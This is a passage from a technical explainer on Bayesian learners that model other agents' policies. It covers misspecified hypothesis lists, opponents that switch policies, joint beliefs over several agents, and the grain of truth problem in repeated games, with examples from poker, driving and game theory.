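Here D(μ‖π) is the average KL divergence per round from the true policy μ to candidate π, assuming these averages converge. If a single candidate has the smallest divergence, its weight approaches one, even if that divergence is large. For the same reason, a learner that relies on a small fixed sample of policies can become confident in a wrong one.

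Suppose an opponent strictly alternates between Left and Right, and the learner has the same three candidates, all of which ignore the history. In every pair of rounds, the 0.9 policy's weight is multiplied by 0.09, the 0.5 policy's by 0.25 and the 0.2 policy's by 0.16, before the learner rescales them. The 0.5 policy has 90 per cent of the weight after ten rounds and 99 per cent after twenty. The learner ends up certain that the opponent is tossing a fair coin, even though the next move is predictable. It keeps losing 0.69 nats per round, while a forecaster who expects the opposite of the last move loses nothing after the first round.

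The learner won't detect the mistake from its payoffs. In matching pennies, it expects to break even whatever it plays, and it does break even if it tosses a coin, even though a player who noticed the opponent's pattern would win every round.

The limit on log loss still holds in a weaker form. Its derivation works for any candidate, even one that did not produce the actions, so the learner's total loss exceeds the best candidate's by at most the logarithm of one over that candidate's prior weight. Here the learner does about as well as the 0.5 policy, which is no better than guessing.

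How much a bad list matters depends on the task. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy also consider an opponent that alternates between Left and Right, starting with Left. The learner has to match the opponent's action once. With two wrong candidates, one that always plays Right and one that repeats Left, Right, Right, the learner succeeds by the second round, when the opponent and both candidates play Right. But if the only candidate plays Right, Left, Right, Left, the learner chooses the wrong action every time and always expects to succeed in the next round. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy call a list "critical" if it can trap the learner this way.

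They also prove that the learner is as likely to finish a task by any given time as one who knew the true types, if both move between equivalent states of the task with the same probabilities. Existing model-checking software can test this condition, but the designer has to supply a description of the real agent. The test is therefore most useful for checking a list of candidate policies against opponents someone has already thought of.

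### Opponents that switch policies

An agent that changes its policy partway through a match causes a similar problem. Suppose it follows the 0.9 policy for 100 rounds and then the 0.2 policy. In a typical run, the three-candidate learner keeps favouring the 0.9 policy for about 31 rounds after the switch. It then favours the 0.5 policy, which the agent never used, until about 400 rounds after the switch, because the early Lefts still count in full.

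A switching prior allows for the agent changing its policy. If the learner assumes a 1 per cent chance in each round that the agent draws a new policy from the list, it multiplies every weight by 0.99 after each update and adds 0.01/3. This stops any weight from falling so low that it takes hundreds of rounds to recover, and the 0.9 policy loses its lead about four rounds after the switch. If the agent never switches, however, the limit on the learner's excess log loss over 1,000 rounds rises from 1.1 nats to 7.8, and it keeps rising in longer matches.

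A simpler alternative is forgetting, in which the learner gradually discounts old evidence. If it raises all the weights to the power 0.95 before each update, the 0.9 policy loses its lead after about six rounds. But the learner then never has more than about 20 rounds' worth of evidence, which isn't enough to tell a policy that plays Left half the time from one that plays it 55 per cent of the time.

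Yang and colleagues tested a learner called Bayes-ToMoP against opponents that switch policies. It updates its beliefs from the result of each game, so it doesn't need to see the opponent's individual moves. It also allows for the fact that the opponent may be modelling the learner, which a later section covers.

In the soccer game, Bayes-ToMoP won 98.2 per cent of the time against an opponent that kept each known policy for 200 games before switching. An older Bayesian method without Bayes-ToMoP's extra layer of reasoning won 99.4 per cent, because it didn't use games to consider whether the opponent was reasoning about it. Against an opponent that did reason about the learner, Bayes-ToMoP won 99.8 per cent and the older method 49.8 per cent. When the opponent alternated between the two behaviours, Bayes-ToMoP won 98.5 per cent and the older method 66.3 per cent.

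### Noticing a policy that isn't on the list

Bayes-ToMoP also monitors its win rate over recent games. If the rate falls below a threshold, it treats the opponent's policy as unknown, trains a new reply by reinforcement learning, and adds both the reply and an estimate of the opponent's policy to its library. Yang and colleagues tested this with an opponent that switched to an unknown policy at the 200th game. Bayes-ToMoP and an earlier method with a similar check both detected the change and eventually learned the best reply. A third method, which lacked the check, continued to match the opponent against known policies and failed.

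Monitoring more recent games makes detecting an unknown opponent more reliable but can delay it. Suppose the learner wins 95 per cent of games against known opponents and 50 per cent against an unknown one, and raises an alarm when its win rate falls below 70 per cent. With a window of five games, the chance of a false alarm is about 2 per cent and the chance of catching the unknown opponent is 81 per cent. A window of 20 games makes false alarms very rare and raises the chance of catching the opponent to 94 per cent, but the learner may lose many games before the window fills with new results. The opponent must also keep the same policy while the learner trains its new reply.

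Tracking the learner's wins can only reveal unknown policies that hurt the learner. It would miss the alternating opponent in matching pennies, because the learner breaks even against it, as expected. A statistical test of the opponent's actions could catch it. If the opponent chose at random, about half of its moves would differ from the one before. Over 20 rounds, the alternating opponent changes its move all 19 times, which a fair coin would do with a probability of about one in 500,000.

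But the learner has to choose the right test. Counting how often the opponent plays Left wouldn't reveal the problem, because the frequency is exactly one half. The probability of the whole sequence doesn't help either, since a fair coin gives every sequence of 20 moves the same probability, about one in a million. Running many tests increases the chance of rejecting a good model by accident. With 20 independent tests at the usual 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent.

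After a failed test, the learner still needs a way to find a better candidate. The survey *Towards Semantic-based Agent Communication Networks* (2026) describes two options. A model by Pöppel and co-workers switches between simple sets of assumptions about the other agent when that agent's behaviour becomes too surprising. Hypothetical Minds, a system by Cross and co-workers, uses a language model to propose and evaluate new hypotheses about an opponent's strategy.

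### A candidate for "none of these"

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy address a bad list of candidate policies by adding a candidate that learns. This candidate represents the hypothesis that none of the others is correct. Bayes' rule moves weight to it when the others predict badly, so the learner doesn't need a separate test.

Suppose the three-candidate learner gives 1 per cent of its prior to a method that counts how often the opponent plays Left after a Left and after a Right, with every count starting at one. Against the alternating opponent, this candidate has 32 per cent of the weight after ten rounds and 99 per cent after twenty. It then gives the correct next move a probability of 0.91. If one of the original three policies were true, adding the new candidate would raise the limit on the learner's log loss by only 0.01 nats.

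This candidate can learn only patterns that its counts can represent. An opponent that repeats Left, Left, Right, Right looks random to a method that remembers one move, because each move is followed equally often by Left and by Right. Remembering two moves is enough to predict this opponent, but each extra move doubles the number of situations the learner has to count separately. With a memory of ten moves there are 1,024 situations, and the learner needs many more rounds before its forecasts become useful. A "none of these" candidate that chooses at random would not help, since the learner would become certain of it just as it became certain of the 0.5 policy.

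### Replies that limit the loss

A learner can also allow for the possibility that its forecast is wrong by choosing a reply that limits its average loss. In matching pennies, tossing a coin guarantees an average payoff of zero against any opponent. If the learner forecasts Left with probability 0.60, always playing Left earns an expected 0.2 points per round, but an opponent that switches to Right could take a full point each round. If the learner plays Left in a random quarter of rounds and tosses a coin in the rest, it expects to earn only 0.05 points per round, but its average loss can't exceed 0.25 points per round.

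Shen and How (2022), in *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition*, use a cautious prior. They argue that a learner with no observations should expect its opponent to play an equilibrium strategy, because preparing for one makes the learner hard to exploit. Computing an equilibrium is impractical in their games, so they train a group of five opponent policies as a substitute. The learner then searches for one policy that fits the observed play and stays close to the group, and trains against that policy.

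The experiments used two simulated robots, a swimmer and an ant. The learner controlled part of the robot's body and earned points for moving forward, while the opponent controlled the rest and earned points for moving backward. The learner played ten episodes against an opponent it had not played before. As the learner adapted, a second opponent trained continuously to exploit it.

Shen and How scored adaptation to the first opponent from 0, for a learner trained only against the group, to 1, for one trained directly against that opponent. They scored robustness to the second opponent from 0, for the learner trained directly against the first opponent, to 1, for the learner trained against the group. For the swimmer, their method scored 0.50 for adaptation and 1.01 for robustness. Without the cautious prior, adaptation rose to 0.67 but robustness fell to −0.92, so the learner was easier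 to exploit than one trained directly against the first opponent. For the ant, removing the prior raised adaptation from 0.60 to 0.76 and lowered robustness from 0.79 to −0.60.

These scores probably overstate the method's performance a little, because Shen and How chose its settings by looking at results against both opponents. The group of five policies only approximates an equilibrium, so unlike the coin toss in matching pennies, it doesn't guarantee a limit on how much the learner can lose.

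## How does the method extend to several agents at once?

With several other agents, the learner needs beliefs about combinations of policies, because the outcome may depend on what two or more agents do at the same time. The basic method still works. The learner draws one policy for each agent, simulates them all together, and repeats. It can often keep a separate posterior for each agent, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of agents. But separate posteriors don't work when the agents' policies have a common origin or when the learner can't see who did what, because accurate forecasts for each agent can then combine into a bad forecast for the group.

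### Beliefs about policy profiles

A policy profile for n other agents is a list (π₁, …, πₙ) with one policy for each. In every round the agents act at the same moment and each randomises on its own, so the probability of their combined action is the product of the probabilities under their policies. Bayes' rule then gives

$$w_t(\pi_1,\ldots,\pi_n)\;\propto\; w_0(\pi_1,\ldots,\pi_n)\prod_{j=1}^{n}\prod_{\tau=1}^{t}\pi_j(a_{j,\tau}\mid h_\tau)$$

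where a_{j,τ} is agent j's action in round τ. If there are eight agents with ten candidate policies each, the learner has to keep 10⁸ weights.

Now suppose the learner's prior treats the agents' policies as independent, so that w₀(π₁, …, πₙ) is a product of separate priors w₀,ⱼ(πⱼ). Each factor on the right then involves only one agent's policy. The learner can group the factors by agent and rescale each group separately:

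$$w_t(\pi_1,\ldots,\pi_n)=\prod_{j=1}^{n}\frac{w_{0,j}(\pi_j)\prod_{\tau}\pi_j(a_{j,\tau}\mid h_\tau)}{\sum_{\pi'}w_{0,j}(\pi')\prod_{\tau}\pi'(a_{j,\tau}\mid h_\tau)}$$

Each fraction is the ordinary posterior for one agent, so the learner needs 80 weights instead of 10⁸. To compute the separate factors, it must also see every agent's actions and whatever part of the history each policy depends on.

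Albrecht and colleagues note that most research on the method assumes independent policies. Under this assumption, agents can still react to one another. If one driver always brakes when the car ahead brakes, the two cars will often slow down together. But the learner can't work out which policy the driver behind is following by finding out how the driver in front behaves.

### What links the agents' policies

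Missing information can link the learner's beliefs about two agents even if its prior treats them as independent. Suppose each of two drivers is aggressive with probability one half, and aggressive drivers sound their horns while calm ones do not. The learner hears one horn but can't tell whose it was, so it knows that exactly one driver is aggressive. Each driver's posterior probability of being aggressive is still one half, and multiplying the two would give a probability of 1/4 that both are aggressive, even though that is impossible.

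Hidden cards have a similar effect in poker. Three-player Kuhn poker adds an Ace to the Jack, Queen and King of the two-player game. Suppose the learner holds the King and bets, and both opponents fold without showing their cards. They must have held two different cards from the remaining three. If they fold card c with probabilities f₂(c) and f₃(c), the likelihood of what the learner saw is

$$\tfrac16\sum_{c\neq d}f_2(c)\,f_3(d)$$

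Because the opponents' cards come from the same pack, c and d must differ, so this sum doesn't factor into a product of one sum for each opponent, as it would if the cards came from separate packs. The resulting dependence between the opponents' policies can be weak. Suppose each opponent is equally likely to be timid, folding every card, or sound, folding every card except the Ace. After this hand, the probability that both are sound is 0.125, while multiplying the separate posteriors gives 0.141.

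When agents share an origin, their policies are related before the learner has seen any of them act. Two cars may run the same software, or two trading programs may have gone through the same training. Watching one then teaches the learner about the other. If the learner is certain that all eight agents follow the same policy, it needs only ten weights, and every agent's actions count as evidence about that one policy. The problem is harder when the policies are related but not identical.

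### Simulating everyone together

To forecast what several agents will do, the learner can follow these steps:

1. Draw a policy profile from the posterior. If the posterior splits, draw each agent's policy separately. Otherwise, draw the whole profile at once.
2. Starting from the current history, draw an action for each agent from its policy, choose the learner's own action according to the plan it is considering, and add them all to the simulated history.
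3. Repeat the second step up to the last round of interest, keeping the same profile, and record whether the event in question happened.
4. Go back to the first step and run another simulation. The share of runs in which the event happened is the forecast.

One thousand runs with eight agents over ten rounds require 80,000 action draws. If each agent had three actions, an exact calculation would have to consider about 10³⁸ possible futures for every profile. To choose among its own plans, the learner repeats the simulations for each one and picks the plan with the highest average payoff.

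When the posterior doesn't split into a separate one for each agent, each sample can hold a complete profile, meaning one policy for every agent, as in the particle-based planner by Schwartz and colleagues. The planner's prior covers whole profiles, so it can include teams whose policies belong together. However, the space of possible beliefs grows exponentially with the number of agents.

The agents have to share one simulated history because they react to one another. If the learner simulated two cars separately, it could find that each has a clear road through a junction and miss that they would collide. The review *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) describes the same problem in forecasts of how people move. Separate forecasts for each person can combine into scenes that contradict the joint forecast. Separate forecasts remain common because they take less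 computation and suit the standard benchmarks. An early exception, Social GAN from 2018, uses the same random draw to forecast everyone in a scene, which allows their movements to fit together.

The usual scores can hide these contradictions. Researchers often let a program predict several possible futures and score only the closest one. Suppose two drivers reach a junction, and the first waits while the second goes. The program predicts two futures, one in which both wait and one in which both go. If researchers choose the closest future for each driver separately, they take the first driver from one and the second from the other, and the program gets a perfect score. *Joint Metrics Matter* (2023) recommends averaging the error over all the agents in each future before choosing the closest, so either future here would count as wrong about one of the two drivers.

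### How many simulations are enough

The number of profiles grows exponentially with the number of agents, but the number of simulations needed for a given accuracy may not grow. Each run produces a single result, such as whether a collision happened. If the result always lies between zero and one, its standard deviation is at most 0.5, and the average of K independent runs has a standard error of at most 0.5/√K. With 1,000 runs, the standard error is at most about 0.016 whether there are two agents or 200, although each run takes longer with more agents.

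This doesn't hold for totals, such as the number of aggressive drivers, because their range grows with the number of agents. It also concerns the absolute error, which can be small even when the forecast of a rare event is badly wrong. If eight drivers are independently aggressive with probability one half, all eight are aggressive with probability 1/256. In 1,000 runs, the learner should expect about four such cases and has a 2 per cent chance of seeing none. Estimating the probability to within about a tenth of its value takes roughly 25,000 runs. With 20 drivers, it takes about 100 million.

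To study a rare combination of policies, a learner can draw those policies with higher probability than the posterior gives them, then weight each run to correct for this. If it draws each of the 20 drivers as aggressive with probability 0.9, all 20 are aggressive in about 12 per cent of runs. Each of those runs gets a weight of (0.5/0.9)²⁰, or about eight millionths.

The event may also be much more likely than the learner estimates. If all 20 cars run the same software, the probability that all of them are aggressive is one half, and a few hundred simulations are more than enough to sample that case.

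### The same forecasts, but different risks

Suppose the learner wants to merge into traffic between two drivers, each aggressive with probability one half. Merging gains 1 point if at least one driver makes room and loses 2 points if both are aggressive, while waiting scores 0.

| What the learner knows about the drivers | Chance that both are aggressive | Average points from merging |
|---|---|---|
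| Exactly one sounded a horn | 0 | 1 |
| Their policies are independent | 1/4 | 0.25 |
| They run identical software | 1/2 | −0.5 |

The separate forecasts are the same in every row, but the learner should merge in the first two cases and wait in the third. Write x and y for the two drivers' probabilities of blocking the learner, which may both be uncertain. The chance that both block it depends on the product xy, and the average of a product is

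$$\mathbb{E}[xy]=\mathbb{E}[x]\,\mathbb{E}[y]+\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)$$

The covariance is −1/4 in the first row, zero in the second and 1/4 in the third. A learner that multiplies its separate forecasts ignores this covariance.

This is why Ganzfried adds a condition to the theorem that a learner loses no expected payoff by replying to the average of its posterior. If there are several opponents, the average must keep their joint distribution. With identical software, the correct average gives probability one half to "both aggressive" and one half to "both calm". Two drivers randomising independently could not produce this, so the average is no longer a policy profile. If the opponents are independent under the posterior, the learner can average each opponent's complete plans separately. Separate averages are also enough if the payoff is a sum of parts that each depend on a single opponent, such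 as the total from several two-player games.

Thompson sampling needs the joint distribution too. With identical software, a learner that drew the two policies separately would pair an aggressive driver with a calm one half the time, and would then reply to a profile it knows to be impossible. (Whether the learner's own policy might be linked to the others' is a question for a later section.)

### Three-player poker

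*Opponent Modeling in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, Wang and Chiswick, 2022) tests a learner against two opponents in three-player Kuhn poker. Positions rotate after every hand, so the learner keeps six models, one for each opponent in each position, with ten sampled policies in each model. After every hand, it updates the weights of the 100 pairs of policies the opponents could have been using, summing over the possibilities for any cards it didn't see. With n players and k samples for each opponent, it would have to update kⁿ⁻¹ combinations, which is again 10⁸ for eight opponents and ten samples.

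The learner played a Nash equilibrium strategy for the first 100 hands of a match, then a best response to its models. Its opponents were three different equilibrium strategies and ten programs that students had written for a class. For every group of three players, the researchers ran ten matches of 3,000 hands in each of the six seating orders, using the same cards each time to reduce the effect of luck.

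The learner came first, winning 48 thousandths of a chip per hand. The equilibrium strategies won 37, 35 and 30, and the best student program won 34. The standard errors were at most 0.6 thousandths, so the learner's lead is too large to be due to chance.

The learner's results depended heavily on the prior. In the winning version, the policies were random variations on an equilibrium strategy. When Ganzfried and colleagues centred them on random play instead, the learner lost 54 thousandths of a chip per hand and finished second to last. The two priors differed only in their centre and were equally strong, with starting counters that added up to four at each decision. Ten policies scattered around random play probably include few that resemble a competent opponent. The learner also did better with more samples.

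The program tracks combinations of policies in its joint posterior, but before choosing a reply it averages each opponent's action probabilities separately at every decision. This discards the links that hidden cards create between opponents, and the links between one opponent's successive decisions. By the condition in Ganzfried's later paper, the program's reply may therefore not be the best one. The learner also treats an opponent's policies in different positions as independent, so seeing someone bluff in first position doesn't change its forecast of how they play in last position.

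### Deciding when to overtake

*Multipolicy Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving via Changepoint-based Behavior Prediction* (Galceran, Cunningham and colleagues, 2017) uses policy profiles to control a self-driving car. The candidates are seven hand-written policies: stay in the lane, change lane to the left or right, and turn left, turn right, go straight or yield at a junction.

Drivers switch policies every few seconds, so the system first looks for when each nearby car last switched, using up to 30 seconds of observations. It then works out how the car would have moved since that switch under each policy, and gives more weight to policies that match the path the car took. The system assumes that the cars' policies are independent, so the probability of an assignment (one policy for each nearby car) is the product of the probabilities of the individual policies.

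About once a second, the system evaluates each policy its own car could follow. It pairs that policy with different assignments of policies to the other cars and simulates ten seconds of driving for each pairing, with the cars reacting to one another. It scores each simulation on criteria such as progress and smooth steering, then averages the scores, weighted by the probability of each assignment. It chooses the policy with the best average, so the choice depends on the whole posterior rather than a single draw.

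The researchers tested the predictions on 67 recorded paths. The system identified the right policy with over 85 per cent accuracy when given half of a path, but did poorly when given less than 30 per cent. They also checked whether it could detect behaviour that none of its policies explained. It correctly flagged two bicycles and a bus making a wide turn, and accepted three ordinary cars.

They then tested the whole system in simulation and on a real car, which had to overtake two others on a three-lane road. Each simulation of the next ten seconds typically took 270 milliseconds, so the researchers examined how many they could leave out. Using only the most likely assignment led to a different decision from the full set 3 per cent of the time. Adding the assignments that were nearly as likely removed all the differences. Two methods that capped the number of simulations differed from the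 full set in 6 per cent of decisions, because they sometimes left out one of several almost equally likely assignments. This was one scenario with two other cars, so the error rates could be quite different in heavy traffic. The full set had at most 12 simulations here, and the researchers expected to be able to run it for up to four vehicles.

The independence assumption could fail on a real road. Several drivers may change lanes to avoid an obstacle ahead that the self-driving car can't see. The system would treat their decisions as unrelated and underestimate the chance that they all change lanes together. A simulated driver also can't switch policies partway through the ten seconds, except to return to normal driving after finishing a manoeuvre.

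### Counting actions instead of naming agents

In a large group, it often matters how many agents do something but not which ones. If 100 agents choose among three actions, there are 3¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. But the number of possible counts, such as 50 agents choosing the first action, 30 the second and 20 the third, is only

$$\binom{100+2}{2}=5{,}151$$

The learner can calculate the probability of every count without listing any profiles, as long as its posterior splits. It starts with no agents and adds them one at a time. For each count so far and each of the three actions the next agent could take, it multiplies the count's probability by the forecast probability of the action, then adds the result to the probability of the new count. With 100 agents this takes about half a million steps, even if the learner has a different forecast for every agent.

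*Individual Planning in Agent Populations* (Sonu, Chen and Doshi, 2015) applied this to police planning for protests at three sites. The police must decide where to send two units of troops, and the outcome depends on how many peaceful and how many disruptive protestors go to each site. The program counts the two kinds separately. It also ignores actions that make no difference, since two units are enough to calm a site however many protestors arrive.

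For five protestors and a three-round plan, counting reduced the computation time from 2,480 seconds to 18 and gave a plan of exactly the same value. The program could plan three rounds ahead for more than 1,000 protestors in about 4.5 hours, but it had to consider only a sample of the observations the police might make.

Counting loses nothing if the payoffs, the observations and the way the situation changes all depend only on the counts. Otherwise, it discards information the learner needs. For example, a driver needs to know whether the car that brakes is just ahead or half a mile away. Counting also still requires beliefs about individuals, because those beliefs produce the forecasts that go into the counts. To save memory, Sonu and colleagues keep these beliefs separate for each protestor, given the state of the protests. They therefore can't directly represent a group of protestors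 who coordinate, but they suggest adding candidate policies that respond to a common signal.

### Learning about the whole population

The learner may not know what share of the agents it meets follows each policy. It can put a prior on these shares and assume that each agent's policy is an independent draw from them. What it learns about some agents then improves its forecasts for others.

Suppose an unknown share of drivers is aggressive, and the learner considers every share from zero to one equally likely. Before observing any drivers, it predicts that the next one is aggressive with probability 1/2. After it has established that seven of the first ten drivers are aggressive, that probability becomes 8/12, by the same counting rule that applies to a single agent's actions.

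The policies are no longer independent, because meeting an aggressive driver suggests that aggressive drivers are common. Before the learner has seen anyone, the chance that two drivers are both aggressive is 1/3, and at that probability merging in the earlier example is worth exactly as much as waiting. The effect is much larger in a big group. The probability that more than 60 of 100 drivers are aggressive is about 40 per cent under this prior, but less than 2 per cent if each driver is independently aggressive with probability one half. A learner that ignores its uncertainty about the share will therefore be far too confident about the total. A learner that redraws a single agent's policy every round makes the same mistake, but over time instead of across agents.

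Once the learner fixes the shares, the posterior again splits into a separate one for each agent, so the learner can sample profiles by Gibbs sampling. The Hanabi learner used a simplified form of this. In each pass, the learner draws a policy for each agent, using the current shares as the prior and the agent's own actions as evidence. It then counts how many agents have each policy and draws new shares from a Dirichlet distribution with those counts added to its parameters. For eight agents with ten candidate policies each, a pass requires computing only 80 weights, but the learner has to make many passes before the draws represent the posterior well.

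The weakness of this approach is that it treats all the agents as members of one population. If the learner has met 98 drivers and all were calm, it gives the next one a 1 per cent chance of being aggressive. Suppose an aggressive driver cuts in at 80 per cent of opportunities and a calm one at 20 per cent. The new driver has to cut in four times in a row before the learner gives aggression a probability above 50 per cent, whereas once would be enough if it had started with even odds. This low starting probability is sensible if the driver comes from the same population, but a mistake if the learner has crossed into a city where people drive differently.

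### Modelling only some of the neighbours

An opinion poll estimates what millions of people think by asking a small sample of them. Eck, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable Decision-Theoretic Planning in Open and Typed Multiagent Systems*, apply this idea to groups of agents. The learner picks some of its neighbours at random, predicts their actions, and assumes that the whole group will choose each action in the same proportions. To get a proportion within e of the true one with 95 per cent confidence, the number of neighbours it has to model out of N is at least

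$$\frac{N\,(t/2e)^2}{N-1+(t/2e)^2}$$

where t is a number close to 2 that depends slightly on the sample size. For 50 neighbours, the learner needs to model 34 to get within 0.1, or 18 to get within 0.2. The saving is modest in a group this small, but about 100 neighbours are enough for an error of 0.1 however large the group is.

Eck and colleagues tested the method on simulated wildfires with up to 50 firefighters, who can't communicate and sometimes leave to refill their tanks. The program tracks each modelled neighbour's presence separately, because a table of every combination of present and absent firefighters would have about a trillion entries for 40 neighbours. It then simulates possible futures, drawing an action for every firefighter from the estimated proportions.

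In four of the five test settings, the method earned more than both simpler planners, and in the fifth it matched the better of them. Modelling fewer neighbours improved the results in the four harder settings because each simulation took less time, so the program could run more of them in the 5 or 20 seconds it had for each decision. In one setting, sampling error also helped. The firefighters had several equally good fires to choose from, and their imperfect samples led them to favour one fire instead of spreading out at random. Modelling fewer neighbours reduced performance only in the simplest setting, where the program already had time for enough simulations.

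Eck and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward the learner can lose by modelling only some neighbours. This limit is probably loose in large problems, because it multiplies the error in each count's probability by the number of possible counts, which reached 9.7 million in these tests.

A sample can also miss an unusual neighbour. If one of 50 agents behaves in a way that could ruin the learner's plan, a random sample of 18 leaves it out 64 per cent of the time. Drawing every agent's action independently from the same proportions also distorts the totals. If 25 agents always go left and 25 always go right, exactly 25 go left every time, but the simulated number has a standard deviation of about 3.5. If all 50 follow a common signal and go the same way, the simulations will almost never produce a unanimous result.

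The wildfire experiments tested planning more than learning from behaviour. Each firefighter worked out its neighbours' policies in advance by solving a simplified version of their task, so the experiments don't show how well sampling neighbours would work if the learner also had to infer their policies from their behaviour.

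## Can agents that predict one another hold consistent beliefs?

Agents that predict one another can hold consistent beliefs, but this is difficult to arrange. Each agent's candidate policies must include the policies the others actually follow, which depend on the others' own beliefs about everyone else. A few small sets of policies have this property, but two impossibility results rule out most natural ways of finding larger ones. A mathematical device called a reflective oracle avoids both results, provided all the agents share the same one.

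### The regress

Suppose Ann and Ben play matching pennies over and over, and Ann wins when the coins match. To predict Ben, Ann needs candidate policies for him. If Ben is also a Bayesian learner, his policy is to start from certain beliefs about Ann, update them and play a best response. Those beliefs are about Ann's policy, which she is trying to choose.

Ann and Ben can't predict each other by running each other's programs, because Ann's program would run Ben's, which would run Ann's, and neither would ever finish. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a scene in *The Princess Bride* where a man tries to deduce which of two cups is poisoned by working out what his opponent expects him to deduce.

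Ben still follows a fixed policy even though he learns, so Ann could in principle have it on her list. She needs a set of policies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that set. Game theorists call the search for such a set the grain of truth problem, because each player's prior must give some probability to the other players' actual policies.

If Ann and Ben each consider only one policy for the other, and the two policies form a Nash equilibrium, their beliefs are consistent but they have nothing to learn. If they instead try to consider every possible policy, their priors must give zero probability to nearly all of them, because there are uncountably many policies and a prior can give positive probability to only countably many.

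### Reasoning to a fixed depth

One way to stop the regress is to cut it off. An interactive POMDP extends the planning problem from the section on computation, in which a single agent can't see the full state of the world, by adding models of the other agents to the state. Han and Gmytrasiewicz define the states that agent i considers at level l as

$$IS_{i,l}=S\times M_{j,l-1}$$

where S is the set of physical states and M_{j,l−1} is the set of models of agent j at the level below. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats the others' actions as noise. A level-1 agent thinks the others are at level 0, a level-2 agent thinks they are at level 1, and so on.

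In a single round of matching pennies, a level-0 Ben expects Ann's coin to be random, so he has no reason to prefer either side. If he shows heads out of habit, a level-1 Ann predicts this and shows heads, so a level-2 Ben shows tails. A level-3 Ann then shows tails, and a level-4 Ben shows heads. The predicted choice flips every two levels and never settles.

The weakness is that every agent assumes the others reason less deeply than it does, so two agents that reason to the same depth are both wrong about each other. If Ann reasons at level 3 and Ben at level 4, she loses. Over many rounds she may notice that he isn't behaving as expected, but she can't learn the right model from any evidence, because it isn't among the models she considers.

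Deeper recursion also takes much more computation. Each sampled model of the other agent includes that agent's beliefs about models one level down, and those beliefs need their own samples. With 2,000 samples at each level, a level-2 agent has four million samples to update and a level-3 agent has eight billion. Even so, one extra level can be worth having, as it was for Bayes-ToMoP in the soccer game.

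### When mutual learning leads to equilibrium

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, set no limit on depth and asked what happens if the players' beliefs are consistent. Their theorem concerns a game that the same players repeat forever, with everyone seeing all the actions. Each player knows their own payoffs, though not necessarily anyone else's, and gives less weight to later payoffs. Each has independent beliefs about the others' policies and plays a best response to them. The crucial condition, called the grain of truth, is that every player's prior gives positive probability to the policies the others actually follow.

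Under these conditions, the players learn to predict the future of the game. Their play eventually comes to closely resemble an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount ε by changing only their own policy.

The limit on log loss from the section on forecasting explains much of the result. Because Ann's prior gives Ben's true policy positive weight, her total excess loss stays limited however long the match lasts, so bad forecasts must become rare. The same is true of Ben. Once both respond to nearly correct forecasts of what will happen, neither can gain much by switching policies.

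Kalai and Lehrer's proof requires slightly less than a grain of truth. Each player need only give positive probability to every set of histories that has positive probability under the true policies. This condition is still demanding. Suppose Ben shows heads with probability 0.63 in every round, and Ann's prior over this probability is uniform. The share of heads will converge to exactly 63 per cent with probability one, but Ann's prior gives that event probability zero. Her forecasts for the next round still converge to 0.63, so players can learn to predict without meeting the condition, but the theorem no longer guarantees that they will.

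The survey article *Belief Learning* cautions that the players approach an equilibrium of the whole repeated game, which has many equilibria when the players are patient, including some in which they cooperate for fear of retaliation. It adds that the theorem covers only what the players do, so their beliefs about what would have happened if they had acted differently can stay wrong forever. Two players may cooperate indefinitely because each thinks the other would never forgive a defection, even if both would forgive one.

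### A set of policies that contains its own best responses

Kalai and Lehrer illustrated the condition with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each candidate policy cooperates until a set round or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. One candidate has no set round, so it defects only after the other player has.

Suppose two players each get 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Payoffs lose a tenth of their value with each round of delay. Ann and Ben have both cooperated so far, and Ann thinks Ben will either cooperate for as long as she does or defect from round 20 onward, whatever she does.

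If Ann defects in round 19, she gets 5 points and then 1 per round, which is worth a total of 14 when valued in round 19. If she keeps cooperating until Ben defects, she gets 30 against the first kind of Ben and 11.1 against the second. Defecting in round 19 is better only if she gives the second kind a probability above about 0.85. In that case, she cooperates until round 19 and then defects forever. Otherwise, she cooperates for as long as Ben does. Both policies are already in the set.

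Other beliefs over the set give the same result. Once anyone has defected, every candidate defects forever, so the best response is to defect too. Before that, a player only has to choose when, if ever, to defect first. If both players' priors give every policy in the set positive weight, each has a grain of truth about the other, and they end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

Leike and colleagues point out that adding tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, removes this property. Suppose Ann now gives probability 0.8 to the Ben who defects from round 20 and 0.2 to tit-for-tat. Her best response is to defect in round 19, as before, and then cooperate in round 20. If Ben is playing tit-for-tat, he will cooperate in round 21. Ann defects in that round, and if Ben cooperates, she cooperates from round 22 on. This plan is worth about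 16.2 points from round 19, compared with 14.0 for defecting forever and 14.9 for cooperating until Ben defects.

None of the candidates behaves like this. The original policies never return to cooperation, and tit-for-tat never defects first. If Ben has the same candidates, he has no correct model of Ann. Adding her new policy to the list would give him one, but would change the best responses again. Leike and colleagues consider this typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the agents it predicts.

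### Why a rich set of candidates undermines itself

Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed an obstacle to a simple argument that game theorists had hoped to make. The argument was that players with open-minded beliefs learn to predict each other and then, by Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, converge to equilibrium.

Suppose Ann and Ben each believe that the other is tossing a coin with an unknown bias. If Ann started with a uniform prior and has seen six heads and four tails, she forecasts heads with probability 7/12, and her best response in the next round is to show heads for certain. Ben's best response is also deterministic unless his forecast is exactly one half. They therefore rarely randomize, and their choices change as the counts change, so neither is following a policy that the other considers possible.

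Giving the agents longer memories doesn't make their beliefs consistent. If each believes that the other's policy depends only on the last k rounds, each must remember more than k rounds to respond optimally, which contradicts the other's belief.

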